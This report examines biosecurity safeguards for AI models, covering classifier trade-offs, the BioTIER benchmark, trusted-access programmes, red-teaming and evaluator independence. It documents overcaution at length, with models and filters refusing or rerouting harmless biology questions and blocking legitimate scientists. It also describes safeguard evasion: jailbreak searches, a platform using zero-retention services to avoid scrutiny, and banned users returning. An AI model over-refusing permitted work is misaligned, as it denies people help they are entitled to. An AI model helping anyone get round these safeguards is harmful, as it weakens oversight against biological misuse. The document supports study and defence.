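Investigators need records of past conversations, but customers may have good reasons not to let an AI company keep any. A hospital, for example, has to protect its patients' details, and a drug company may not want to reveal an unpublished discovery. Some services therefore offer zero data retention, meaning the provider does not store the content of requests and answers. A classifier can still check each exchange as it happens, but nobody can later look for patterns across past exchanges.

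In the first of Anthropic's five cases, the platform used a zero-retention service to hide the content of its users' requests and avoid scrutiny. Its users continued to reach Claude through such services after the bans. Anthropic concludes that safe access to advanced biology requires some data retention, as well as account and institutional information that helps establish who the users are. Anthropic had acknowledged in 2025 that its own monitoring has to work within limits on privacy and retention.

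A company could compromise by keeping only the exchanges that a classifier flags. That would protect most customers' privacy, but the company would miss the patterns that monitoring is supposed to reveal, in which each message looks harmless and only the sequence is suspicious. In the hypothetical service with ten million conversations, the company would also still store about 10,000 innocent ones, and its staff might read some of them.

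Retained records do not always identify the person using an account. One account in the September report belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Records from such an account mix several people's work, and banning it removes all of them, including any who have done nothing wrong. Banned users can also return under new names, as the operator in the first case did.

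### The release pause of November 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, the most capable ones, until its misuse filters improve. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, announced the decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Classifiers had been part of Anthropic's case in May 2025 that it could safely release Claude Opus 4, but their shortcomings were now a reason to hold back its successors. The pause does not affect models already on general release, which still depend on the existing filters.

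## Can safeguards stop misuse without blocking scientists?

The filters that Anthropic wants to improve can miss requests they should block and can also block legitimate ones. So far, the models that most reliably refuse dangerous biology questions also refuse harmless ones most often. Developers are trying to reduce both errors with better classifiers. They also offer trusted access, which gives vetted people or institutions a model with fewer restrictions.

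### Why the two errors are linked

A classifier typically gives each request a score for how dangerous it looks, and the system blocks any request that scores above a cut-off. Some harmless requests score higher than some dangerous ones, so no cut-off separates the two groups perfectly. Lowering the cut-off blocks more of the dangerous requests but also more of the harmless ones.

As an invented example, suppose that harmless requests score 0 on average and dangerous ones score 2, and that both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A better classifier might push the averages further apart, to 0 and 4:

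| Classifier | Cut-off | Dangerous requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 2.3% | 50% |
| Original | 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Original | 2 | 50% | 2.3% |
| Better | 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

With the original classifier, the developer can miss fewer dangerous requests only by blocking more harmless ones. The better classifier misses as few dangerous requests as the original does at its strictest setting, and it blocks far fewer harmless ones.

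The best cut-off depends on how bad each error is. Let *p* be the probability that a request is dangerous, *D* the harm from answering a dangerous request and *B* the harm from blocking a harmless one. Blocking does less expected harm than answering when:

*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

If a dangerous answer is 100,000 times as harmful as a needless block, the developer should block any request with more than about a one in 100,000 chance of being dangerous. Nearly all the people it blocks will then be innocent, but the developer can reduce the harm to them, for example by sending their requests to a weaker model instead of refusing.

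### How BioTIER measures both errors

SecureBio designed its BioTIER benchmark to test for both errors in biology. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe 542 prompts that 15 experts with PhDs wrote by hand. Reviewers had to agree on each prompt before it entered the benchmark. The prompts fall into three tiers:

| Tier | Prompts | Content | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
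| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow set of the highest-risk topics | No general user |
| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern | 149 | Research methods with notable potential for misuse | Verified scientists |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including basic questions about sensitive subjects | Everyone |

A model that serves the general public should therefore refuse 398 of the prompts and answer 144. The experts varied the tone, length and directness of the prompts so that a model could not do well just by reacting to alarming words.

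Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models from ten developers and gave each model every prompt ten times, producing about 280,000 responses. A prompt blocked by the developer's own filter counted as a refusal. Otherwise, a jury of three smaller models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, voted on whether the response contained the specific substance requested in the prompt. The jury reached a consensus on about 96% of the responses it graded.

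BioTIER counted an answer with a warning as an answer, and a reply that gave general information instead of the requested detail as a refusal. A safe completion of this kind therefore earns credit on a dangerous prompt but loses credit on a harmless one. The jury did not check whether answers were correct, so BioTIER measures which requests a model will answer, not how much its answers would help an attacker. The tests also left out jailbreaks, follow-up questions and languages other than English.

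### What SecureBio found

The 52 models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the 398 prompts they should have refused. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest share, but it also answered only 76.3% of the 144 harmless prompts, the lowest share of any model. On average, it answered about 14 prompts it should have refused and refused about 34 harmless ones. Most of the models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but many of those models refused very few prompts of either kind.

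Earlier research on other subjects reached similar conclusions. Marshall and colleagues cite OR-Bench, which compared 32 models and found that those that blocked more harmful requests also tended to reject more harmless ones. They also cite FalseReject, in which further training reduced refusals of harmless requests without making the model less safe.

BioTIER's results also suggest that the trade-off between stopping misuse and helping scientists is not fixed. Claude Opus 4.8 correctly refused 94.9% of prompts, only 1.5 percentage points fewer than Sonnet 4.6. It also answered at least 86% of the harmless prompts, as did every other Claude model except Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Sonnet 4.6 was therefore only slightly more cautious than Opus 4.8 but refused considerably more harmless prompts.

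The 76.3% figure for Sonnet 4.6 comes from a harmless tier in which 10 of the 24 themes are deliberately close to the boundary, so it does not mean that the model refuses a quarter of ordinary biology questions. Most of the over-refusals by the strictest models were in these themes, though students, teachers and journalists might reasonably ask such questions. Anthropic's models were also more likely than other developers' to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones.

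A single theme accounted for 42% to 45% of the dangerous prompts that the four strictest models wrongly answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in that theme, which SecureBio did not name in its publication. A lower cut-off would be a poor fix for such a specific gap, because it would also block more harmless questions in every other area. Targeted training could close the gap while blocking far fewer harmless questions.

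### The same model, weeks later

SecureBio retested four leading models on 2 July 2026, weeks after their first tests in May. It used the same prompts and grading, but three of the four had changed considerably:

| Model | Correct refusals in May | Correct refusals in July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |

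The share of harmless prompts that each model answered changed by at most about two percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the most encouraging case, because it became much safer while still answering almost as many harmless prompts. In May all of its refusals came from the model itself, and by July nearly all came from a filter around it. Google probably added or tightened a classifier after release.

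A company that chose GPT-5.5 in May for its refusal rate would have had a noticeably more permissive product under the same name by July.

### Asking a different model

A strict model offers limited protection if an attacker can take the same question to a more permissive one. Marshall and colleagues counted a prompt as answered if a model refused it in at most six of ten runs. By that measure, the most permissive model answered 379 of the 398 prompts that should be refused, or 95.2%. Adding a second model raised the total to 384. Six models together answered 388, and every model refused the remaining ten.

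Combining models helped more among the stricter ones. The four models retested in July together answered about 60% of the prompts, and none of these answers came from Claude Opus 4.8.

These figures probably overstate the danger, because permissive models are often weaker and may make errors that a novice cannot recognise. But the gap in ability is narrowing, and an attacker needs no technical skill to try another chatbot. Marshall and colleagues want developers to agree on a minimum set of content that every model refuses. They acknowledge that developers who follow the same standard could have the same blind spots.

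A common minimum would also help scientists if it were narrow. Developers could then concentrate on the small top tier and have less reason to block whole fields. But a developer with an unusually capable model may still want to block more than the minimum, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5.

### Claude Fable 5 and the rerouted questions

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026), the company had initially considered the underlying model too dangerous to release. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reports that the older Claude Opus 4.8, not Fable 5, would answer most questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Anthropic calls this a fallback and expected its safeguards to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

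That average is a poor measure of what biologists experienced. If 3% of sessions concerned biology and the system rerouted all of them, 97% of sessions would be unaffected, but a biologist would almost never get an answer from Fable 5.

Researchers objected as soon as they learned of the rerouting, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) writes that the over-blocking became a running joke. One observer joked that the model would not explain how babies are made. Users also reported that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task, so rerouting could interrupt work as well as make answers slightly worse.

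Anthropic gave two main reasons for making the filter so broad. Its tests indicated that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some very complex biological tasks and significantly help a malicious user. Anthropic also estimates that developing a precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Using a crude filter let programmers and other users have the model immediately.

This reasoning is fairly convincing for a temporary measure. Biologists could still use Opus 4.8, so they missed an improvement but didn't lose an existing tool. The argument weakens the longer the broad filter stays in place, because the harm to research grows while other users have already had the benefit of an early release.

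In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules it uses to train its biology classifier. It described harmless uses in much more detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks, in which the system reroutes a request, fell by about 85% across its products. The change mainly helps people with everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork, though doctors and nurses also get more help with clinical tasks.

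The 85% reduction is not a measure of how much the classifier itself improved, because Anthropic could have achieved the same reduction by raising the cut-off and missing more dangerous requests. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content. But it did not publish a rate of missed requests alongside the 85% figure, so outsiders could not tell from the announcement whether the change had reduced safety, or by how much.

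Professional biologists gained much less. Fable 5 still passed dual-use requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* shows that the newer model still reroutes many biology questions that its safeguards flag.

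### Outside evidence from autumn 2026

SecureBio's regular tracking provides some of the evidence missing from Anthropic's August announcement, though for a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, which has safeguards similar to those of Fable 5.1. On 29 October, Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of BioTIER's 144 harmless prompts, and a week later it answered 56.7%. It refused close to 99% of the dangerous prompts both times. One would expect this pattern from a better classifier. SecureBio traces the change to the filter around the model, which fits Anthropic's statement that it had continued to reduce false alarms.

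The change in Grok 4.7 looks more like a higher cut-off for refusing. Its correct refusals fell from 88.5% in early October to about 80% in early November, while it answered slightly more of the harmless prompts. It had already answered nearly all of those, so users with harmless requests had little to gain.

Even after improving, Opus 5.5 refused about 43% of the harmless prompts, compared with 24% for Sonnet 4.6 earlier in the year. Anthropic's safeguards have become stricter overall as its models have become more capable, and the recent changes have removed only some of the resulting unnecessary refusals.

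### What trusted access offers

Trusted access lets the developer know who is asking, which the text of a request rarely shows. In the formula above, vetting lowers *p*. Suppose a virology question has a one in 50,000 chance of being part of an attack when it comes from the general public. With a cut-off of one in 100,000, the developer should block it. If vetting makes an attack ten times less likely, the chance falls to one in 500,000, and the developer should answer it.

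By May 2025, Anthropic was exempting some users from its classifiers after staff checked whether their organisations were legitimate, followed its policies and kept information secure. In June 2026, it limited Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, to selected biology researchers and members of Project Glasswing, its programme for cybersecurity defenders, according to HLTH (2026). It then worked with the US government on a wider programme for life scientists, and Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reported in late August that the first participants had enrolled.

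OpenAI has a general programme for research institutions, which it describes in OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. It also offers GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for research in the life sciences, to groups working on public health and defence against biological threats. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* sets out who can apply. The main programmes compare as follows:

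| Programme | Who may qualify | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science professionals | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards |
| OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program | Selected institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI | A less restricted version of OpenAI's services |
| OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense | Qualified teams in any country whose defensive projects have a clear public benefit | Sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind and help with launching their tools |
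| OpenAI's government access | Selected US government and allied partners with approved health or biodefence missions | GPT-Rosalind |

Vetted users still face restrictions. Anthropic says its safeguards for verified scientists are more permissive but still apply. OpenAI keeps safety, security and accountability controls on GPT-Rosalind, and its ban on creating biological weapons applies to everyone. Marshall and colleagues recommend that developers remove content in BioTIER's top tier from training data and that models refuse to provide it even to verified scientists, except researchers who test whether the removal worked. Under their proposal, verified scientists with institutional oversight could access middle-tier content, though developers might still restrict questions about the pathogens that governments regulate most tightly.

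For some work, fewer restrictions may matter more than a stronger model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports results from a 24-hour test of designing proteins that bind a target. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored 82.6%, and Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1%. A protein designer who cannot get Mythos might therefore lose little by using Opus, if the safeguards for verified users allow the work.

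The first users of GPT-Rosalind show what kind of work OpenAI intends it for. Fourth Eon Biosecurity plans to test the model in a system that screens DNA orders by what the sequence would do, which could catch dangerous designs that don't resemble anything on an existing list. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government research centre, is studying how AI could help scientists choose promising treatments for new biological threats. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, wants to cut the time needed to make a vaccine against an epidemic to 100 days. These are established organisations with defensive aims, so they are relatively easy to approve. A university group that studies how a virus evolves, with no immediate product, would be harder to approve.

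### Small and foreign laboratories

Vetting favours organisations that already have the right paperwork. OpenAI sensibly considers an institution's biosafety and security controls before it grants special access. A large drug company has staff to document these controls, but a four-person start-up may not, and an independent scientist may have no institution to vouch for them. OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims, and those who cannot pass the vetting will continue to face that friction.

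Cheaper subscriptions do not solve this problem. In August 2026, Anthropic offered scientists around the world 10,000 free or discounted places for a year. Heads of laboratories at academic or non-profit institutions could apply and then add colleagues. But biologists and chemists on this plan were limited to Opus-class models because Fable still blocked their professional questions.

Researchers outside the United States face a further obstacle because governments, as well as companies, may control access. The US government restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks over cybersecurity concerns. When it lifted the restrictions, Mythos 5 remained available only to approved US organisations, according to ERP Today's *life sciences AI*. A vaccine researcher in Brazil or Kenya could therefore have lost access for reasons unrelated to biology. Rosalind Biodefense is more open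 in principle because it accepts qualified applicants from any country, though OpenAI's separate government access is for the United States and its allies.

Excluding these laboratories also reduces safety. Outbreaks often begin far from the best-funded research centres, and local scientists may be the first to study them. Researchers whom one company turns away can use a more permissive model, where there may be no monitoring for misuse. Developers could reduce the problem by letting universities or public health agencies vouch for smaller groups, and by approving specific projects rather than requiring everyone to have the security of a large company. This would let in more legitimate scientists, but developers would have to rely on other organisations' checks.

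### Insiders

Marshall and colleagues warn that verification can confirm a person's identity without revealing their intentions. They add that users may share their login details, impostors may fake credentials, and institutions differ in how well they oversee their staff. Some of these weaknesses have technical remedies. For example, a developer can tie an account to a physical security key and look for logins from unexpected places, but such measures would not stop a malicious insider.

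An insider may also be more dangerous than an anonymous novice, because he or she already has training, equipment and perhaps access to pathogens. In the earlier example, vetting reduced the chance of an attack to one in 500,000, so it was reasonable to answer the question. If a hostile insider could do ten times as much harm as an outsider, the cut-off would fall from one in 100,000 to one in a million, and the developer should block the question again. Vetting justifies fewer restrictions only if it lowers the probability of misuse by a larger factor than it raises the possible harm.

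That calculation supports giving scientists help with the middle tier of BioTIER and continuing to withhold the top one. Dual-use methods are useful to many legitimate researchers, so blocking help with them hinders legitimate work. Few scientists need a chatbot's help with the highest-risk topics, and helping the wrong person with those would be much worse. A developer can also limit each approval to the work the scientist has described, so that someone who designs enzymes does not automatically get help with viruses.

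Vetted users still need monitoring, because initial checks cannot detect a later change of purpose. Anthropic requires users of Mythos models to accept 30 days of data retention by default. It is developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards for customers that do not want Anthropic to hold their records. Under this system, automated monitoring runs on data stored in the customer's own systems. How well this would work against a hostile institution depends on whether the institution could alter or delete the records before they were checked.

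## What can expert red-teaming show?

Attackers try to get past classifiers, and some vetted users work with classifiers switched off. A developer therefore needs to know how the layers of protection perform both alone and together. Red-teaming, in which authorised testers look for weaknesses, can prove that a fault exists, but it gives much weaker evidence that no faults remain.

### Three tasks with one name

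"Red-teaming" can mean measuring what an unprotected model can do, judging how harmful its answers are, or trying to defeat the finished safeguards.

To measure a model's ability, testers try to get the most dangerous help it can give, ideally from a version without safeguards. The results help a developer decide whether the model has reached a capability threshold. Before the release of Claude Opus 4, some of Anthropic's outside red-teamers reported that it performed "qualitatively differently from any model they previously tested". Anthropic cited their finding when explaining why it was applying stricter protections.

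Judging whether an answer is harmful takes expertise in biology. A layperson cannot easily tell an answer that would help an attacker from a long technical one that is wrong or only repeats a textbook. Developers need expert judgements to write their policies and to check the AI graders that score most answers. OpenAI had people with master's degrees and doctorates in biology help create and validate its test data.

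Testers who try to defeat the finished safeguards need the product as users will get it, with every layer running. OpenAI calls this testing end-to-end red-teaming and wants its testers to act like a determined, well-resourced adversary. Government bodies also do such testing, as UK AISI did for OpenAI with ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.

A dangerous answer from a model without safeguards shows what the model is able to do, while the same answer from the finished product shows that the safeguards failed. Readers therefore learn very little from a developer's report that "experts red-teamed the model" unless the developer also says which version the experts had and what they were trying to do.

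The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry body that helped fund the Active Site trial, also separates assessments of a model's capabilities from assessments of its safeguards. It thinks outsiders can help with both by confirming a company's results, testing its claims with their own methods, or supplying expertise the company lacks.

### Why OpenAI pairs its experts

OpenAI found that few people can both get past a model's safeguards and judge whether its answers about biology are harmful. Expert red-teamers may not recognize a harmful answer, and most biologists have no experience of getting past safeguards.

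A jailbreak specialist or a virologist working alone could reach the wrong conclusion. The specialist might get four pages of laboratory instructions out of a model and report a serious failure, although a virologist would see at once that the instructions could not work. The specialist might also ignore a two-line answer that contained the one detail an attacker lacked. A virologist with no experience of jailbreaks might ask a few direct questions, receive refusals, and conclude that the safeguards are sound.

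OpenAI uses both biologists and jailbreak specialists to test its system, from whether the safeguards cover the right risks to how hard they are to break. For the most sophisticated attacks, it puts them on the same team. The biologist can then tell the jailbreak specialist during the attack whether the model's answers are useful, and the specialist can change approach. This helps because some jailbreaks make a model's answers much worse, as Anthropic found with its classifiers. OpenAI's announcement does not include results showing how much more paired teams find than separate ones.

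An automated grader can do some of the biologist's work. But the one in Anthropic's public challenge graded jailbroken answers against the unprotected model's answers, so it could give credit for mistakes that both contained.

Computers can also do some of the attacker's work. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single A100, a common AI chip. OpenAI also reproduces the jailbreaks that people report, fixes them and tests again. An automated search can try far more variations than a person, but it needs a reliable way to recognise a dangerous answer.

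Some organisations employ both kinds of expert. According to *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), SecureBio tripled the staff of its AI team in 2025, and the team now covers virology, machine learning, software engineering and policy. But such organisations are scarce, so developers tend to rely on the same ones. SecureBio advised Anthropic on how an attacker might use Claude and has assessed several OpenAI models. If its experts overlook a risk, more than one company may overlook it too.

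### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra is a good example of an outside assessment that changed a model before its release. The whole process took about three weeks:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio gets access to the model |
| 30 October | SecureBio gives OpenAI its preliminary findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions |
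| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |

SecureBio published a summary and a longer technical report on 2 December.

OpenAI gave SecureBio versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards. One had no biological safeguards. Others could still refuse because of their training but had the biological classifiers turned off, and others had the full safeguards of the public product. By comparing them, SecureBio could work out which layer was responsible for a refusal.

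SecureBio gave the model knowledge tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and longer tasks that it had to carry out on a computer. It also ran BioTIER, and its virologists questioned the model by hand to see what it knew and how willing it was to answer high-risk questions. The finding that SecureBio considers most consequential concerned requests in one hazardous category:

| Version | Requests refused |
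|---|---|
| No biological safeguards | 0% |
| Early version, classifiers off | 2.1% |
| Updated version, classifiers off | 100% |
| Three versions with full safeguards | 100% |

Earlier OpenAI models had refused every request in this category with their classifiers off, a protection that GPT-6.2 Astra lacked. It sometimes replaced the dangerous part of a request with something harmless and then continued to help. SecureBio accepts that this can reduce the direct risk but warns that a user could still apply the help to harmful material.

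A test of the finished product alone would have missed the fault, because the classifiers blocked every request in the category throughout the assessment.

The fault would have mattered whenever the classifiers were bypassed or turned off. Suppose a jailbreak gets 100 requests of this kind past the classifiers but has no effect on the model itself. At the rates SecureBio measured, the early version would answer about 98 of them and the updated version none. A vetted user with the classifiers off would see the same difference.

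OpenAI runs its own checks for lost protections. When preparing GPT-6 Astra, for example, it retested the model against jailbreaks found in earlier testing. But a test for known jailbreaks may not reveal that a model has stopped refusing plain requests. OpenAI supplied the corrected version only after SecureBio's preliminary findings, which suggests that OpenAI's own tests had not caught the problem before it handed over the model.

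### How much the correction proves

The updated version refused every request in the test, so OpenAI fixed the fault that SecureBio had reported, but it is less clear how far the improvement extends. OpenAI had a week between the preliminary findings and the new versions, and it knew which category had failed. It could have corrected the behaviour on that kind of request and left a similar weakness elsewhere.

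SecureBio's general practices make a very narrow fix harder. It reports overall results so that developers cannot pinpoint individual tasks, and it does not let them train on any part of its tests. It also keeps some tasks private and regularly compares models' results on these with their results on the shared tasks. A model that had only learned the shared tasks should do worse on the private ones.

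A perfect score in one category may also overstate how reliably a model refuses in general. Earlier in the year, SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol on BioTIER's much broader set of prompts. The model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones, while the best models refused more than 90% of the high-risk prompts.

SecureBio's list of its main tests of GPT-6.2 Astra does not include a sustained attempt to jailbreak the finished product. The versions with full safeguards refused 100% of the requests in the test. That is good evidence of how they respond to those requests, but it does not show how long the safeguards would hold against a skilled attacker.

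### Why a failed attack proves little

Even a determined attempt to break a safeguard can end too early. If Anthropic had stopped its week-long public challenge after five days, it could have reported that hundreds of people had tried and failed to find a universal jailbreak.

A simple model gives an idea of how much a longer search can rule out. Suppose that skilled testers find universal jailbreaks at an average rate of *r* per hour, and that this rate stays constant. The chance that they find none in *t* hours is:

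*P*(none) = e^(−*rt*)

The chance of finding no jailbreaks falls to 5% when *rt* is about 3. For the 1,700 unsuccessful hours that red-teamers spent on Anthropic's later classifiers, this gives a rate of 3 ÷ 1,700, or about one jailbreak every 570 hours. The result is good evidence against a much higher rate, but it cannot rule out one close to that. At that rate, a hundred equally skilled people who each spent a 40-hour week on the problem would find about seven jailbreaks.

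The real rate could be far lower, or even zero. Attackers may also be less skilled than the people Anthropic recruited. But they can share what they learn, and they have months to work on a model after its release. SecureBio, by contrast, had 18 days between first getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report, and it had the updated versions for only the last seven.

Experts' judgements also vary, as those of Anthropic's three chemists did, so replacing one member of a panel that small could easily change its verdict.

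Outside testers also depend on the developer for the versions they test. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which has a working group trying to make the results of biology evaluations easier to compare, points out that a result describes a particular system under a particular procedure (NTI, 2026). The system includes the model's standing instructions, tools and safeguards as well as the model itself, and changing any of these could change the result. SecureBio asks for versions as close as possible to those developers will release, but a developer can adjust its classifiers the day after the launch, and several models' BioTIER results have changed considerably within weeks.

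Readers can check only part of the evidence. SecureBio withholds hazardous material, including anything from the part of BioTIER that models should refuse. It also lets developers identify confidential business information in a report before publication, but they may not remove a result because it is unfavourable. SecureBio promises to disclose whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. This is a reasonable way to protect the public, but outsiders still have to trust SecureBio's judgement of how dangerous the withheld requests were.

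### The AEF-1 standard

That trust depends partly on whether the assessor is independent of the developer. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that test AI systems, published a standard for this in December 2025. The standard, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, comes with a checklist, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce, a non-profit research organisation, founded and chairs the Forum. SecureBio is also a member and helped write the standard.

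SecureBio groups AEF-1's conditions under five headings. Its publications provide some evidence on each for the GPT-6.2 Astra assessment:

| Condition | Evidence from SecureBio |
|---|---|
| Sufficient access | It had versions with and without each layer of safeguards, and it published the dates of access |
| Few conflicts of interest | Its policy forbids payment that depends on results, forbids control by developers, and requires it to disclose any funding |
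| Freedom to choose methods | OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio kept control of the methods |
| Openness about methods and results | It published a technical report with its methods, results and limitations |
| Protection of sensitive information | Its policy allows redactions for safety and confidentiality, but not to hide poor results |

The assessment appears to meet the conditions on access, methods and openness well. The table's evidence on conflicts of interest and redaction is weaker, because it describes general policies rather than this assessment. For example, SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of their assessments and accepts no money for others. SecureBio's technical report includes a review of the assessment against AEF-1, but SecureBio did this review itself.

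SecureBio was still more open about its tests than developers had been about theirs. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three companies' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19. The reports often left out details that readers needed to interpret a score.

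### Gaps in the standard

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest are looser than those of ordinary scientific journals. The checklist covers whether evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the assessment, but not specifically whether they left the company a month earlier or hope to join it. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

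One of Bak-Coleman's examples is METR's assessment of Anthropic, during which one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR correctly answered "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own report, which disclosed the talks, so METR seems to have been more open than the checklist required. A less careful organisation could have given the same answer without mentioning the talks.

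AEF-1 forbids a developer from controlling its assessor, but it does not expressly forbid a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in the AI research company Goodfire in 2025. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors, who work inside a developer. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

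The objection that applies most directly to SecureBio is that an assessor may soften its findings because it wants the developer to invite it back. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address this. SecureBio needs these invitations because it cannot test an unreleased model or switch off a company's classifiers without the company's help. It ended its report on GPT-5.6 Sol by thanking OpenAI for the opportunity and saying it looked forward to more work with developers.

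SecureBio's record gives some reassurance about its independence. It published GPT-5.6 Sol's 66% refusal rate, which was well below the best models' results, and it described the fault in GPT-6.2 Astra plainly. But OpenAI had already corrected that fault, so publishing it did the company little harm and showed that OpenAI responds to criticism. A developer's refusal to fix a serious fault before release would be a harder test of SecureBio's independence.

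In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) also objects to the Forum's membership, describing a "revolving door" between AI companies, the charities that fund AI safety work, and many of the Forum's members. Such ties are a good reason to ask for fuller disclosure than AEF-1's checklist requires, though they do not prove that any particular finding is wrong. They are also hard to avoid in a small field, where the people who understand a company's models best have often worked for an AI company.

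The AI Evaluator Forum has since proposed stronger conditions for embedded assessors in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter to leading AI companies that more than 100 people signed in September 2026. The signatories want assessors to have full editorial control and no other significant business with the developers. They also want each company to admit several organisations and let them publish their disagreements, which would make one assessor's blind spot easier to notice.

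These standards mainly cover who does the testing and what they publish. Developers and assessors have less guidance on how hard testers should try to break a safeguard. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published best practices for outside evaluators in July but excluded the red-teaming of safeguards.

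### Who chooses the assessor

Developers usually decide whether to invite outside experts. Miles Brundage worked on policy at OpenAI for seven years and now runs a non-profit institute that promotes independent audits. He told Fortune in January 2026 that nobody was forcing companies to work with outside experts and that companies were working out the norms by themselves.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rest on tests by AI companies or by assessors they select. It proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund assessors. If the clearinghouse also chose who tested each model, assessors would have less reason to please the developer. Assessors would still need the developer to provide versions without the usual safeguards. SecureBio, for example, could not have found the fault in GPT-6.2 Astra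 using the public product.

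## What do CAISI and UK AISI contribute?

CAISI in the United States and UK AISI in Britain are government bodies that test leading models for dangerous abilities and look for weaknesses in their safeguards. They do not depend on developers for money. UK AISI's tests have led OpenAI to repair its biological safeguards. But both bodies need developers to give them access to models, and neither can stop a release.

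### Origins, money and agreements

Both bodies began in late 2023 as "AI safety institutes". Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, when ministers told it to focus on security threats, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. It is a directorate of the government's science and technology department, according to its website. In September 2026 the government appointed Jade Leung as the institute's vice-chair and as security adviser to the AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

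CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. The Biden administration created it, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most published accounts of its testing call it CAISI.

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026). Its whole budget would pay for about five laboratory trials like Active Site's, and CAISI also has to cover cybersecurity and other risks. UK AISI has spent much of its larger budget on people. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with bringing top technical staff into government even though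 private companies pay more.

CAISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. They let CAISI test models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. UK AISI also works with OpenAI voluntarily and has a research agreement with Google DeepMind.

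### What a government can add

Developers base their biology rules on published science and consultants' advice. Governments also have classified intelligence, which may show who is trying to make a weapon and what obstacles they face. A government tester who knows this can focus tests on the kinds of help these people lack, without telling the developer why.

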